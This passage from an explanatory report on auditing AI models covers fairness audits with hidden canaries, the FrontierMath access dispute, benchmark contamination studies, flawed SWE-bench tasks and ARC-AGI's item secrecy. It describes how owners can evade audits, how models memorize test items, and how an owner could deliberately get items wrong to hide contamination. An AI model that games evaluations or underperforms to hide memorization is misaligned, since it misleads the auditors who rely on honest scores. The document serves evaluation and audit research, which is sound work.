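Suppose that the pool has 1,000 men and 1,000 women, and that the model's gap is again one point over the limit. Altering ten answers would bring the gap in the pool down to the limit. But a random 400 applications might by chance show a larger gap than the pool does, so an owner who wants to be fairly sure of passing has to alter more. Godinot and colleagues calculate a safety margin for the owner:

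γ = √(2 · ln(4/δ) / *n*_min)

Here δ is the risk of failing that the owner will accept, and *n*_min is the size of the smaller group in the audit set. With a 5% risk and 200 people in each group, the margin is about 21 points. The owner then has to alter

(gap − limit + γ) × size of the smaller group in the pool

answers, which comes to (0.01 + 0.209) × 1,000, or about 220. That is 11% of the pool. Each canary now has an 8.8% chance of exposing the owner, and five canaries catch it about 37% of the time, compared with 2% in the open audit.

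### What the theorem leaves unproved

Godinot and colleagues call figures like the 220 lower bounds on the number of alterations, but their theorem shows only that 220 are enough for a 95% chance of passing. It doesn't show that an owner with fewer would fail. The margin comes from a worst-case formula, and a tighter version in an appendix reduces the number to 198 and the chance of detection to about 34%.

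A direct calculation gives a much lower number. Suppose the limit is 25 points, and the model approves 60% of the men and 34% of the women. If the auditor draws 200 of each at random, the owner needs to alter only about 80 answers for a 95% chance of passing, and five canaries would detect the changes about 15% of the time, which is still clearly better than 2%.

An owner that will settle for even odds of passing needs only ten alterations. Ten out of 2,000 is the same share as two out of 400, so the chance of getting caught is again 2%. The size of the pool doesn't matter in itself, because a pool ten times larger would need ten times as many alterations. Two alterations guarantee a pass in the open audit, but when the checked answers are secret, ten alterations raise the owner's chance of passing from about four in ten to about a half. A proof that the protocol makes cheating hard would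 have to show that an owner who alters fewer than a certain number of answers will fail with at least a certain probability.

The figure of 220 also makes sense only if the limit is at least 21 points, because the owner has to push the gap that far below the limit and can't make it smaller than zero. Under a five-point limit, a model with a six-point gap would need 60 alterations to remove the gap completely, and five canaries would catch the owner 11% of the time. With an audit set this small, even an honest owner whose model approved exactly half of each group in the pool would fail a five-point limit about a quarter of the time.

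### Credit, re-arrest and hate speech

Godinot and colleagues trained models on three public data sets: records of whether credit card customers defaulted, the COMPAS records used to predict whether defendants will be rearrested, and HateDay, a collection of Twitter posts labelled for hate speech. They set the limit at half of each model's measured gap and assumed the owner wanted an 80% chance of passing. Nobody cheated in these experiments. The researchers calculated how many answers such an owner would alter and put the number into the detection formula, with *q* = 0.8 and an audit set half the size of the pool.

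| Data and groups compared | Gap, in points | Smaller group's share of pool | Altered answers, open audit | Altered answers, R²esPIR | Caught by 50 canaries, open audit | Caught by 50 canaries, R²esPIR |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| COMPAS, race | 16.4 | 34% | 39 | 156 | 68% | 90% |
| COMPAS, gender | 14.8 | 19% | 20 | 79 | 44% | 68% |
| Credit, gender | 2.8 | 40% | 38 | 152 | 20% | 36% |
| Credit, age | 2.7 | 37% | 34 | 134 | 18% | 33% |
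| Credit, education | 4.4 | 18% | 27 | 107 | 15% | 27% |
| Credit, marriage | 0.9 | 46% | 14 | 56 | 8% | 15% |
| HateDay, language | 0.8 | 8% | 7 | 26 | 1.5% | 2.8% |

Hiding the audit set nearly doubles the chance of detection in most rows. With only five canaries, the best result is 21%, for race in COMPAS.

The doubling depends on the assumption that the owner removes the whole gap under R²esPIR. Godinot and colleagues assume this when the safety margin is larger than the limit, because the formula then can't guarantee the owner an 80% chance of passing. They write that the margin exceeded the limit in some of the settings, but their figures imply that it did so in all seven. In the open audit, the owner removes only half the gap. It therefore alters four times as many answers under R²esPIR as in the open audit, in a pool twice the size of the audit set, which doubles the share altered.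 An owner that estimated its risk more accurately might stop sooner.

HateDay shows that the method can do little for a small group. Posts in the smaller language group make up 8% of the pool and the gap is under one point, so the owner can remove the gap by altering 26 of the 36,450 answers. To avoid this, the auditor can draw equal numbers from each group and ask for a pool with more people from the small one. Godinot and colleagues also suggest making the owner answer for the smaller group first. Any later alterations would then have to fall on the larger group, where each one moves the rate less. They warn that the order of the requests might give the owner useful information.

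### What it costs and what it doesn't check

Retrieval takes little time or network traffic. Fetching one answer from a 128-kilobyte list, which can hold about a million yes-or-no answers, took about a millisecond and 8 kilobytes of traffic. At that speed, fetching the answers for an audit set of 400 would take under half a second. Each retrieval from an 8-gigabyte list took 3.6 seconds and 2.4 megabytes of traffic. These figures exclude the preparation before the first query. The owner's main extra work is running the model on 2,000 items instead of 400, which is trivial for a credit model but could matter for a language model that writes long answers.

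The protocol takes so little work partly because the owner commits to a list of answers rather than to a model. The owner sees the whole pool before answering, so it could adjust its model to treat those 2,000 applicants fairly and everyone else as before. Its public service would then give the same answers as the list, and every canary would match. Meta's clean-up in Japan was similar, because the ads that staff deleted really disappeared from its platforms. Commit-sample-prove prevents this by making the owner commit to the model before it sees any items.

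The owner also has to trust the auditor's draw. Because the selection is secret, the owner can't tell whether the auditor drew at random or picked the women with the thinnest credit histories. One remedy would be for the auditor to draw with a randomness beacon, as in NoCherry, but mix in a secret string that it commits to beforehand and reveals only after retrieving the answers. The auditor would give up little, since the owner has already seen the whole pool, but it would have to list any canaries it had added by hand.

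### Auditors who already know some of the answers

Canaries are a small amount of private knowledge. In *Robust ML Auditing using Prior Knowledge*, Garcia Bourrée, Godinot and colleagues (2025) study an auditor with a whole private data set of labelled examples. The auditor accuses the owner of cheating if the model's answers disagree with the labels more often than a good model's would. They prove that this method fails if the owner knows the auditor's data, because the owner can then choose answers that look both fair and accurate enough.

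Keeping the data private helps only in part. In experiments on US census records and photographs of celebrities, owners could hide gaps of 10 to 20 points. As the audit grew from 100 to 5,000 items, the gap an owner could hide undetected shrank to zero in only one of four cases. In that case, the models had to recognize whether a person was smiling. Good models all score about the same on this easy task, so the auditor could set a strict threshold. On harder tasks, the auditor has to tolerate more disagreement, and the owner can hide its alterations among honest mistakes.

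Godinot and colleagues present R²esPIR as a way to reduce the need for private data. The auditor must still keep some items secret, because canaries work only if the model's owner can't recognize them, but a few such items may be enough.

The reference answers don't have to match the owner's exactly. *Leveraging Imperfect Sources to Detect Fairwashing in Black-Box Auditing* (Garcia Bourrée, Le Merrer and colleagues, 2023) compares the answers an owner gives through its official audit channel with a second source that the owner doesn't control, such as what ordinary users see. In a simulated audit of 750 queries, 127 cross-checks gave a 70% chance of detecting manipulation. The auditor inferred each person's gender from their name, with 94.2% accuracy. At that accuracy, an honest owner would produce about seven mismatches in 127 checks, so the auditor accuses the owner only when it finds well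 over seven. The owner must not supply the accuracy estimate, because it could understate the accuracy and pass off altered answers as expected errors.

Without any reference answers, an auditor that sees only decisions can do very little to detect cheating. In *Audits Need Access, Data, and Compute. But How Much?*, Goyal, Cen and Ho (2026) trained 1,500 small classifiers and simulated dishonest owners who answered a query with the model's response to a different input. They then trained detectors to tell these responses from honest ones. Detectors that saw only the yes-or-no decision scored an AUROC of about 0.50, no better than guessing, regardless of their size or the number of queries. Adding the model's numerical score raised the AUROC by 0.08 on average. Access to the layer nearest the output added another 0.06, and access to the layer nearest the input added 0.05 more.

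Estimating the gap between two groups, however, benefited more from extra queries and computing than from access to the model's internals. An auditor with only decisions can therefore measure an honest owner's model well but can't tell whether the owner is honest. The classifiers were tiny, with five inputs each, so the exact figures are unlikely to hold for real systems. Under R²esPIR, an owner could list its model's scores instead of its decisions, which might make false answers easier to detect but would reveal more about the model.

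Some manipulation involves no false answers. Chou, Huynh and colleagues (2026), in *Adversarial Multiplicity*, edited credit, income and re-arrest models to reverse the decision on one chosen person while leaving the predictions for nearly everyone else in the data unchanged. They could do this for all but one of the people they considered, while keeping the model's overall error within 1% of the original's. Such a model answers every query consistently, so it would pass a canary check whether or not the auditor's selection was secret. An auditor would need the training data and code to catch the edit. Even with both, the auditor could not detect that an owner had trained many reasonable models and kept the one that suited its interests, unless the owner had registered in advance how it would choose.

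## FrontierMath and the developer that could see the problems

R²esPIR keeps a model's owner from learning which of the model's answers the auditor will read. With FrontierMath, a private set of mathematics problems for testing AI models, one owner, OpenAI, could read most of the problems and solutions beforehand because it had paid for them. Epoch AI, a research institute that tracks progress in AI, ran the test. The public first heard of OpenAI's role on the day the company announced a record score.

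*FrontierMath* (Besiroglu, Glazer and Falkman Olsson, 2024) introduced the benchmark on 8 November 2024. More than 60 mathematicians had written hundreds of new problems, which typically take a specialist hours or days. A program can check each answer, and the answers are so long or complicated that a model has less than a 1% chance of guessing one. None of the models tested solved more than 2% of the problems. The problems were unpublished, which was meant to keep them out of training data.

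### What OpenAI owned and who knew

According to Epoch AI's *Clarifying the Creation and Use of the FrontierMath Benchmark* (January 2025), OpenAI commissioned 300 problems and owns them. OpenAI has the statements and solutions for all but a held-out portion, for which it was to receive only the statements. Epoch may test any company's models on the problems and publish the scores, but needs OpenAI's written permission to show the problems to anyone else.

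Epoch also needed permission to name OpenAI as the sponsor. It asked before the November announcement but got permission only ahead of 20 December, when OpenAI announced o3 and reported that the model had solved over 25% of the problems. Epoch then added a line to its paper thanking OpenAI for its support, but did not say who owned the problems or who could read them.

The mathematicians signed non-disclosure agreements to keep their problems secret, and Epoch told them not to discuss the problems by email or write them in online editors, according to *FrontierMath was funded by OpenAI*, a post on the forum LessWrong. Fortune (2025) identifies the post's writer as an Epoch contractor, who complained that many contributors had not known of OpenAI's connection to the project.

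Tamay Besiroglu, Epoch's associate director, apologized in the replies. Epoch had told some of the mathematicians, but not systematically, that an AI lab was paying, without saying which one. Its contract kept it from naming OpenAI or mentioning OpenAI's access. Epoch later acknowledged that it could still have told every contributor that an AI company was the sponsor. Upstart also paid for the audit of its own model, but readers could see that in the published agreement.

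### A verbal promise

Besiroglu said that OpenAI had agreed not to train its models on the problems, but only verbally. OpenAI said it had not used FrontierMath data to guide the development of o3. When a reader urged Epoch to get the promise in writing, a contributor answered that this would not be very reassuring either, since it was unclear how anyone would check that OpenAI had kept its word, and developers often train on test data without noticing.

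Other readers worried that a promise not to train on the problems would still let a developer run dozens of experimental models on them and keep whichever training method scores best. If Epoch held all the problems, a developer would get one score for each finished model, which is far less useful for choosing a training method. One reader argued that some contributors had probably hoped to build a warning sign of dangerous capabilities, and had instead given a developer a number to optimize.

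OpenAI has a reasonable defence. Another reader estimated from Epoch's job advertisements that the problems cost between $400,000 and $2 million, and Epoch had approached several possible funders before choosing OpenAI. A company that pays for a test usually wants to measure its own progress with it, which is hard without the problems and their answers. Besiroglu also argued that AI labs benefit greatly from test sets they have not contaminated. None of the critics in the discussion produced evidence that OpenAI had trained on the problems.

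Elliot Glazer, Epoch's lead mathematician, said that he believed the o3 score because OpenAI had no incentive to lie about it, but that Epoch could not vouch for the score until it had run its own test. The economist Paul Romer thought this was naive. In *A Harsh Lesson About the World of Tech*, he argued that the fear of losing a reputation restrains scientists, but that a technology company racing to dominate a market gains from a false claim even if the claim misleads people only briefly. He predicted that OpenAI would never allow an independent assessment of o3.

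### Two scores for o3

Epoch tested o3 and reported a score of about 10% in April 2025, according to Gülen (2025) in *OpenAI’s o3 claimed 25%, independent test says “try 10”*. The smaller o3-mini had shown a similar gap, scoring 32% in OpenAI's test and 11% in Epoch's.

Prior access to the problems does not explain these gaps well, since OpenAI had seen most of the problems in both tests. If both tests used the same model and it had memorized the answers, it should have done well in Epoch's test too. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v1, old)* suggests that OpenAI may have used better software around the model, more computing time, or an earlier version of the benchmark with 180 problems instead of 290. These are guesses, since Epoch had no part in OpenAI's runs.

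Glazer read the reasoning that o3-mini produced in its high-scoring run. In a reply to *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, a LessWrong post from early 2025, he describes the reasoning as extremely long and says the model often caught its own mistakes and backtracked until it found a solution it was confident in. Recalling a memorized answer would not take so much work. But he was also fairly sure that the public could not get the same performance from the model.

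Epoch's right to publish its own scores therefore mattered a good deal, because without it the public would have had only OpenAI's figure, produced under conditions OpenAI chose. The gap between Epoch's scores and OpenAI's is also evidence against the suspicion that OpenAI's money had bought Epoch's silence about bad results.

### Scores on seen and held-out problems

Epoch had meanwhile created the held-out portion. In January 2025 Besiroglu wrote as if it already existed, while Glazer said Epoch was still developing it, and the inconsistency hurt Epoch's credibility. Epoch planned to withhold the solutions to 50 randomly chosen problems. Romer objected that OpenAI would still have the problem statements and could pay mathematicians to solve them, perhaps even the mathematicians who wrote the problems.

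Epoch withheld a larger share of the problems from OpenAI in Tier 4, a later set of 50 problems that are harder than those in the original Tiers 1 to 3. Each set has a few public samples, and Epoch scores models on the rest. According to Epoch AI's *GPT-5.4 set a new record on FrontierMath*, OpenAI has all 290 of the remaining statements in Tiers 1 to 3 and 237 of the solutions. In Tier 4, it has the statements and solutions for 28 of the remaining 48 problems, and Epoch keeps both for the other 20.

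A model that had learned the solutions should do better on the problems whose solutions OpenAI has than on the rest. Epoch AI has published this comparison for several OpenAI models, including GPT-5 Pro in *FrontierMath Tier 4* and GPT-5.2 Pro in *New record on FrontierMath Tier 4*.

| Model | Problems | Solved, where OpenAI had the solution | Solved, where Epoch held it out |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 Pro, solved in at least one of two runs | Tier 4 | 3 of 28 (11%) | 5 of 20 (25%) |
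| GPT-5.2 Pro | Tier 4 | 5 of 28 (18%) | 10 of 20 (50%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tier 4 | 7 of 28 (25%) | 11 of 20 (55%) |
| GPT-5.4 Pro | Tiers 1 to 3 | 52% of 237 | 42% of 53 |

On Tier 4, all three models did better on the held-out problems, which OpenAI had not received, than on the ones it had. Epoch AI concluded that there was "no evidence of over-fitting", meaning no sign that GPT-5.2 Pro had adapted to the particular problems OpenAI held. That is true, but if the two groups were equally hard, a gap that large in favor of the held-out problems would occur by chance only about 2% of the time. The held-out problems are probably easier, which could hide a modest benefit from having seen the others.

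Epoch could check this by running a model from a company that never had the problems, such as Google or Anthropic. If that model also did twice as well on the held-out problems, those problems would be easier. If it did about equally well on both groups, OpenAI's models would be unusual in doing worse on the problems OpenAI had seen, which doesn't suggest cheating. The comparison would point to a benefit from exposure only if the outside model's advantage on the held-out problems were much larger than that of OpenAI's models.

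In Tiers 1 to 3, GPT-5.4 Pro scored ten points higher on problems where OpenAI had the solutions, as would be expected if exposure had helped. Epoch says the difference is not statistically significant, and a gap at least that wide would arise by chance about one time in six. The comparison is weak because only 53 problems were held out. A gap would have had to reach about 15 points to be significant, and the data are compatible with anything from a four-point disadvantage to a 25-point advantage on the problems OpenAI had in full.

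More held-out problems would narrow that range, but the comparison would still miss some kinds of advantage. If OpenAI had paid people to solve the 53 problems, its models would do equally well on both groups. If it had used the problems to choose between training methods, the better method would raise both scores. The comparison is good at detecting memorized solutions but much worse at detecting these other uses of the problems.

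Epoch tested GPT-5.2 Pro by hand on the ChatGPT website, so OpenAI's servers received the statements, though not the solutions, of even the 20 problems that Epoch had held back completely. A secure enclave like the one in the Gemini test would have prevented this.

### Errors in 42% of the problems

In May 2026, a notice on Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tiers 1-4* reported that an AI-assisted review had flagged fatal errors in about a third of the problems. After people checked them, Epoch released a corrected version on 12 June. Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* (2026) puts the share of problems with errors at 42%. Epoch corrected 123 problems in Tiers 1 to 3 and 12 in Tier 4, and removed five and seven respectively, a total of 147 out of 350.

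Earlier estimates had been far lower. In 2024, Besiroglu and colleagues had reviewers recheck a random sample of the problems and found errors in about one in 20. Epoch AI's *Less than 70% of FrontierMath is within reach for today's models* (2025) estimated an error rate of 7% at release and reported that Epoch knew of uncorrected errors in only 2% of problems. The benchmark had since grown, but that can't explain much of an eightfold difference. NoCherry and TRUCE rely on a reader recognizing any bad items in a random draw. Epoch's reviewers also had a random sample, and they apparently missed most of the errors in it. Checking one of these problems properly can take an expert nearly as long as solving it.

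Secrecy made this worse, because outsiders could not see the problems without OpenAI's written permission. Only OpenAI, which had most of the answer key, could contest a wrong mark given to its model. In January 2026 Epoch found faults affecting two Tier 4 problems and credited GPT-5.2 Pro and several other OpenAI models with answers it had marked wrong.

Publishing problems does not guarantee that anyone will check them, either. One of the public samples contained a nonsensical formula for four months before an International Mathematical Olympiad medalist found it in about five minutes and reported it. (The problem's author replied that models seemed to have understood what he meant.) *Don't over-update on FrontierMath results*, which the medalist wrote, concluded that few mathematicians had studied even the samples closely, and that the public could not tell what a given score meant. Glazer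 himself doubted that the secrecy was worth the effort it took to explain the results, and suggested testing models on small batches of new problems and publishing each batch afterwards.

The errors distorted estimates of how good the models were. In October 2025 Epoch AI found that 57% of the problems in Tiers 1 to 3 had been solved by at least one model, and estimated that repeated attempts by the models of the time would solve less than 70%. It allowed for errors in 10% of the problems and judged another 20% too hard for those models. About 43% of the problems in these tiers turned out to have errors, so many of those that looked too hard must have been faulty.

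Epoch AI's *The Epoch Brief* (2026) reports that the ranking of models was similar on the original and corrected versions of FrontierMath, but all scores were higher on the corrected one. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 led with 87% on Tiers 1 to 3 and 88% on Tier 4, although Anthropic never had the access to the problems that OpenAI had.

The wrong answers in the old key could also help show whether a model had trained on the solutions. A model that had might reproduce many of them. Without that training, a model would rarely give the same wrong answer unless it made the same mistake as the problem's author, since the answers are nearly impossible to guess. Epoch has old runs of OpenAI's models and could count how often they matched an answer it has since corrected. This check could provide better evidence than the 53 held-out solutions, but Epoch does not mention it in its notice on the correction.

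### When the hardest tier ran out

*GPT-6 Astra*, OpenAI's September 2026 announcement of its new model, reports a score of 98% on Tier 4 and calls the tier saturated. The score is consistent with 40 correct answers on the 41 private problems left after the correction. A test that a model answers almost perfectly can no longer rank the best models or measure how much the next one improves.

OpenAI's access cannot explain a score that high. Epoch had removed only seven problems from the tier, so at least 13 of the 20 it had withheld from OpenAI remained. If Epoch was still withholding them, a model that missed one problem overall must have solved at least 12 of them.

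Epoch AI has changed the terms for its newer benchmarks. *FrontierMath: Open Problems* uses questions that mathematicians have not solved, and Epoch sells access to the programs that check the answers. The funding still comes from the companies under test, but Epoch has committed to offering access uniformly and giving no company exclusive rights.

*FrontierMath Erdős* (Adamczewski and Bloom, 2026) uses 68 published conjectures associated with the mathematician Paul Erdős, all open in August 2026. A model has to prove or disprove each one in Lean, a programming language in which a computer can check every step of a proof. GPT-6 Astra solved two (3%). No company can buy an early look at the solutions, because nobody had them when Bloom chose the problems. Epoch AI acknowledges in *Announcing FrontierMath Erdős* that translating a conjecture into Lean can introduce mistakes, but the conjectures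 are public, so rival companies and mathematicians can look for errors.

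## Replacing test items that model owners may have seen

Epoch AI knew which FrontierMath solutions OpenAI had, but auditors usually can't tell which of their items a model owner has seen. So they have to judge whether the old items still measure anything, and find new ones if they don't.

### How much a leaked test helps

In *Quantifying the Effect of Test Set Contamination on Generative Evaluations*, Schaeffer, Kazdan and colleagues (2026) trained small language models from scratch, with between 34 million and 344 million parameters. They deliberately mixed between 0 and 3,162 copies of MATH, a test of 5,000 competition problems with worked solutions, into the training text.

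Models that had seen ten copies or fewer solved almost none of the problems, just like models that had seen none. At around 100 copies, scores jumped close to the maximum. The researchers then rewrote the problems in two ways. One version changed the wording and kept the numbers, and the other kept the wording and changed the numbers, and so the answers. Even the models that had seen the most copies solved practically none of the problems in either version, because they had learned to recite solutions.

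The 100 copies of the MATH test made up about a fifth of the smallest model's training text and 2% of the largest's, because the test is about 1.4 million tokens long and each model trained on 20 tokens per parameter. No developer would include that much by accident. Training on more fresh text also weakened the effect.

The experiments suggest that a steep drop in score at a higher temperature, the setting that controls how randomly a language model chooses each word, is a warning sign of heavy contamination. Auditors can check for it easily if they can set the temperature. Raising it from 0 to 1 roughly halved the scores of lightly contaminated models but cut those of heavily contaminated ones by a factor of up to 40, because a model reciting a solution has to follow it from the first word to the last.

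These models were too small to solve the problems on their own, so they could improve their scores only by reciting memorized answers. Schaeffer and colleagues caution that the thresholds may differ for larger models. A capable model might need to remember only one detail of a problem to get it right.

### Why OpenAI gave up on SWE-bench Verified

SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from 12 open-source Python projects. The model gets a description of a real bug and the code from before the fix, and hidden tests check whether its own fix works. OpenAI published the collection in August 2024, after three experts had checked each of 1,699 candidate tasks, and it became a standard measure of coding ability. In February 2026 OpenAI stopped reporting scores on it, for two reasons given in *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026).

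At least six engineers examined each of 138 tasks that OpenAI's o3 model had failed to solve consistently in 64 attempts, and they found serious flaws in 59.4%. Most of the flawed tasks had hidden tests that required a detail missing from the task description, such as a function with a particular name. Others had tests for features that the description left out.

The models had also seen some of the tasks. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the solutions and had it question GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash for up to 15 turns per task to find out what they remembered. For some tasks, all three could reproduce the original fix or details of the description word for word. In one case Gemini needed only the task's identification number. GPT-5's questions could have given away the answers, so OpenAI had another model check the strongest cases for such leaks.

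OpenAI doesn't report how many tasks each model remembered, so the audit can't show how many points models gained from having seen tasks before. But GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that OpenAI considered almost impossible. In one of them, the tests required a parameter called edit_only, and the model's written reasoning included the fact that the Django project had added such a parameter around version 4.1. This fact seems to have come from public release notes rather than a leaked copy of the test, but it helped the score in the same way. The 31 tasks account for 6.2 percentage points, about as much as the best score had risen in the previous six months, from 74.9% to 80.9%.

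The flawed tasks also limited honest scores. They make up 82 of the 500, so a model that solved all the sound tasks and none of the flawed ones would score about 84%. A company whose scores have stalled has a motive to blame the test, but OpenAI had put this collection together itself, and it published examples that others can try.

OpenAI recommended a newer collection, SWE-bench Pro, in which the same questioning had turned up fewer and milder cases of memorization. Within eight months, the best score on its 731 public tasks rose from 23.3% to 80.3%. OpenAI then audited that collection too, reviewing the suspicious tasks twice. Software agents and a researcher judged 200 of the 731 tasks broken, and experienced engineers judged 249 broken. OpenAI's *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations* estimates that about 30% of the tasks are broken and retracts the recommendation. An auditor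 gains little by replacing an exposed test with a fresh one if almost a third of the fresh items are broken.

### Questions newer than the model

An owner can't have trained a model on questions written after the model was finished. LiveBench, a test for language models, therefore bases its questions on recent mathematics competitions, scientific papers, news articles and data sets. Every question has an answer that a program can check. According to *Position* (2026), a paper on the evidence behind claims of record scores, LiveBench's makers replace about a sixth of the questions each month, so replacing the whole set takes roughly six months.

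Each question stays fresh only briefly. *LiveBench* (2024) reports that companies' servers receive the questions during a test, and that the benchmark's makers have released the questions along with the models' answers. Suppose the oldest questions are replaced first, and an auditor tests a model two months after its owner finished it, when only a third of the questions are newer than the model. If the model gets 85% of the older questions right and 78% of the newer ones, its overall score is 82.7%, which hides most of the difference. The auditor should therefore report the score on the newest questions separately.

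The auditor also has to know when the owner finished the model. A developer's stated cut-off date for its training data is an unverified claim, and developers often update models after release. A commitment with a reliable time stamp, like the receipts in NoCherry, would establish the date, but it wouldn't help if the model can search the web while it answers.

LiveBench's makers also want the questions to become harder over time, so a lower score on new questions could mean that the model memorized the old ones or that the new ones are harder.

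The bank doesn't need to write new test items, because new loan applications arrive every day. A fairness test can use them almost immediately, as Upstart's auditor did with a recent quarter's applicants. An accuracy test can't use them until borrowers repay or default, and by then the bank might have replaced the model.

### Questions made from templates

An auditor who can't wait for new material can generate it. *GSM-Symbolic* (2024) turned existing school mathematics problems into templates, with blanks for details such as names and numbers. A program can fill in the blanks differently for every test and compute the right answer. For the bank, a template might give an applicant's monthly income and debt payments and ask whether the payments exceed a third of the income. A model that had memorized one version would probably fail on the next, as in the MATH experiments.

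Generating many versions of each template can make a score look more precise than it is. Suppose an auditor generates 100 versions of each of 50 templates, and the model gets every version of 39 templates right and every version of the other 11 wrong. It scores 78%. If the 5,000 items were independent, the standard error, a measure of how far the score is likely to be off by chance, would be 0.6 points. But all versions of a template gave the same result, so the auditor has only 50 independent results, and the standard error is 5.9 points.

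Anyone who has the generator can also exploit patterns in its output. If a template asks for the sum of two numbers between 1 and 5, the answer is 6 in five of the 25 combinations, so a model that always answers 6 scores 20% without doing any addition. An owner could also train the model on a million generated versions. This would be harmless if the bank's real cases followed the template, because the model would have learned the task, but if the templates were only meant to sample a broader skill, the score would overstate that skill.

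Software can generate replacement test items even for some puzzles in the ARC-AGI benchmarks. The researcher François Chollet published the first set in 2019, and the ARC Prize Foundation, a non-profit he co-founded, now runs the series. In the first two versions, the solver sees a few pairs of coloured grids and must work out the rule that turns one grid of each pair into the other, then apply it to a new grid. Re-ARC, a set of public generators, can produce new grids for the 400 training puzzles of the first version.

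*Continual-ARC* (2026) uses these generators to test how systems learn skills over time. The grids are new, but every generated puzzle has a public program that solves it, so a participant could look up the rule. The test's makers forbid this but admit they cannot prevent it. They therefore wrote 98 new rules, kept 50, and showed them to nobody. Participants submit their code, and the puzzles never reach their machines.

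The makers also checked that the new rules were not already in public puzzles. They ran the 400 public solvers on the candidates, and none solved any of them. Then they ran each candidate's own solver on all 1,920 public puzzles from the first two ARC-AGI versions, and dropped six candidates whose solvers also solved between one and three public puzzles. An auditor can do this only when a short program captures the whole item, which isn't possible for a question about a patient's symptoms.

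Even without the original generator, a developer with enough computing power can ask a model to invent puzzles of the same kind and solve them, then check the solutions with a program. It can train on the reasoning that worked and repeat this millions of times. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026), the Foundation's paper on its latest version, argues that something like this has happened to the first two versions, by accident or on purpose. When the Foundation tested Google's Gemini 3 Deep Think, the model's reasoning called the number 3 green and the number 6 magenta. ARC-AGI puzzles use those colours for those numbers, but the prompt mentioned neither the colours nor the benchmark.

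The slip is good evidence that the model had trained on ARC puzzles, which is unsurprising because many are public. It is weaker evidence that the model had trained on mass-produced imitations. In *ARC Prize 2025*, Chollet, Knoop and colleagues (2026) say they can't measure how much such training raises scores.

### Public, semi-private and private items

The Foundation mainly protects its items by sorting them according to who may see them. *Ceci n'est pas une pipe* (2026), a paper about a puzzle-solving program, gives the sizes of the sets in the second version. The third version consists of small video games whose goals the player must discover without instructions.

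| Set | Who sees the items | ARC-AGI-2 puzzles | ARC-AGI-3 games |
|---|---|---|---|
| Public | Everyone | 1,000 for training, 120 for evaluation | 25 |
| Semi-private | The Foundation, and companies' servers during a test | 120 | 55 |
| Private | The Foundation and a few trusted partners | 120 | 55 |

The Foundation's own game studio makes the games. Ten members of the public try each one, and the studio uses it only if at least two of them finish every level. To limit wins by luck, the studio also checks that random play completes a level no more than once in 10,000 tries. It allows easier opening levels, one of which random play completes once in 355 tries.

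Contestants for the Foundation's prize money hand over their programs, which run offline on the private puzzles. During the 2025 contest, ARC Prize showed scores on the semi-private puzzles. It scored entries on the private puzzles only once, after the contest closed, so contestants couldn't use those scores to adjust their programs. The winning entry solved 24% of the private puzzles.

A company that keeps its model confidential won't share it, so the Foundation has to send test items to the company's servers, and it uses the semi-private set for this. ARC Prize's testing policy requires each company to agree to keep none of the data. ARC Prize also turns off web search, because a model could leak a puzzle in a search query. It concedes that some items may still leak over time, and relies on releasing a new version roughly once a year. The best-protected items are therefore never used to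 test confidential models. An enclave like the one in the Gemini test could make that possible, since AVERI used it to run prompts that no model had ever processed.

The agreement to keep no data is only a promise, but the Foundation has refused to test a model without it. In June 2026 it declined to run its private tasks on Anthropic's Claude Fable 5, according to *Claude’s Benchmark Problems*, because Anthropic's new terms let the company keep all traffic for 30 days as a defence against misuse. Customers objected too, and Constellation Research's *Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1, Mythos 5.1 launch addresses price and data retention* describes a later system meant to give them as much privacy as if Anthropic kept no data. By November the Foundation had published scores for a later model, Claude Fable 5.2.

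Scores on the public games mean very little. To show this, the Foundation released a program that gets 100% on all of them by replaying human players' moves. *Do Coding Agents Need Executable World Models, Simplification, and Verification* (2026) reports near-perfect results on the 25 public games but warns that they may not carry over to the hidden games, partly because two of the models came out after the public games were released.

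When ARC-AGI-3 came out in March 2026, the best score on its semi-private games was 0.50%. ARC Prize's *Results* lists 100.00% for OpenAI's GPT-6.2 on 17 November, and more than 97% for models from Google and Anthropic. Nobody has shown that any company trained on these games, but after March every developer knew the format and could have its models practise on similar ones. According to The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol*, Claude Opus 5 was the first Anthropic model developed after the format became public. Opus 5 far outscored Fable 5 on ARC-AGI-3, but did only about as well as Fable 5 and the Chinese model Kimi K3 on Witness, a private set of puzzle games that one researcher maintains.

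The Foundation had foreseen some of this and deliberately made the hidden games unlike the public ones. Secrecy can protect the individual items, but developers can still practise the kind of task.

### Checking for memorized items

An auditor who has both old and new items can test whether the old ones have leaked. Suppose a model gets 425 of 500 old items right (85%) and 390 of 500 matched new ones (78%). The standard error of the difference is

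√(0.85 × 0.15/500 + 0.78 × 0.22/500) ≈ 0.024,

or 2.4 points. The gap of seven points is nearly three times as large. If the model were equally good at both sets, a gap that wide would arise by chance less than once in 200 audits. The data fit a true gap of anywhere between about two and 12 points.

Part of the gap may come from a difference in difficulty, as with FrontierMath's held-out problems. Testing a reference model that can't have seen either set, such as one whose weights were published before the old items appeared, can show how much. If the reference model scores 70% on the old items and 66% on the new ones, four of the seven points probably come from difficulty. The remaining three points have a standard error of 3.8 points, which includes the uncertainty in the reference model's scores, so they are no longer evidence of memorization. Using several reference models would give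 a steadier estimate.

The auditor can measure the difference in scores more precisely with the same number of items by rewriting the old ones, much as Schaeffer and colleagues did with MATH, instead of writing unrelated new ones. Suppose the model gets 380 items right in both forms, 45 only in the original form and 10 only in the rewritten form. The scores are again 85% and 78%, but because each item is compared with its own rewrite, the standard error of the difference falls to about 1.5 points. Rewritten items catch recited answers, but may not catch a model that has learned the method from the leaked solution.

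The check needs only two totals, so an owner could prove both in zero knowledge, or an enclave could release them, without revealing individual answers. The auditor should mix the two sets in one run so that the owner can't treat them differently. To hide the gap, an owner would have to get some old items wrong on purpose, which would lower its score.

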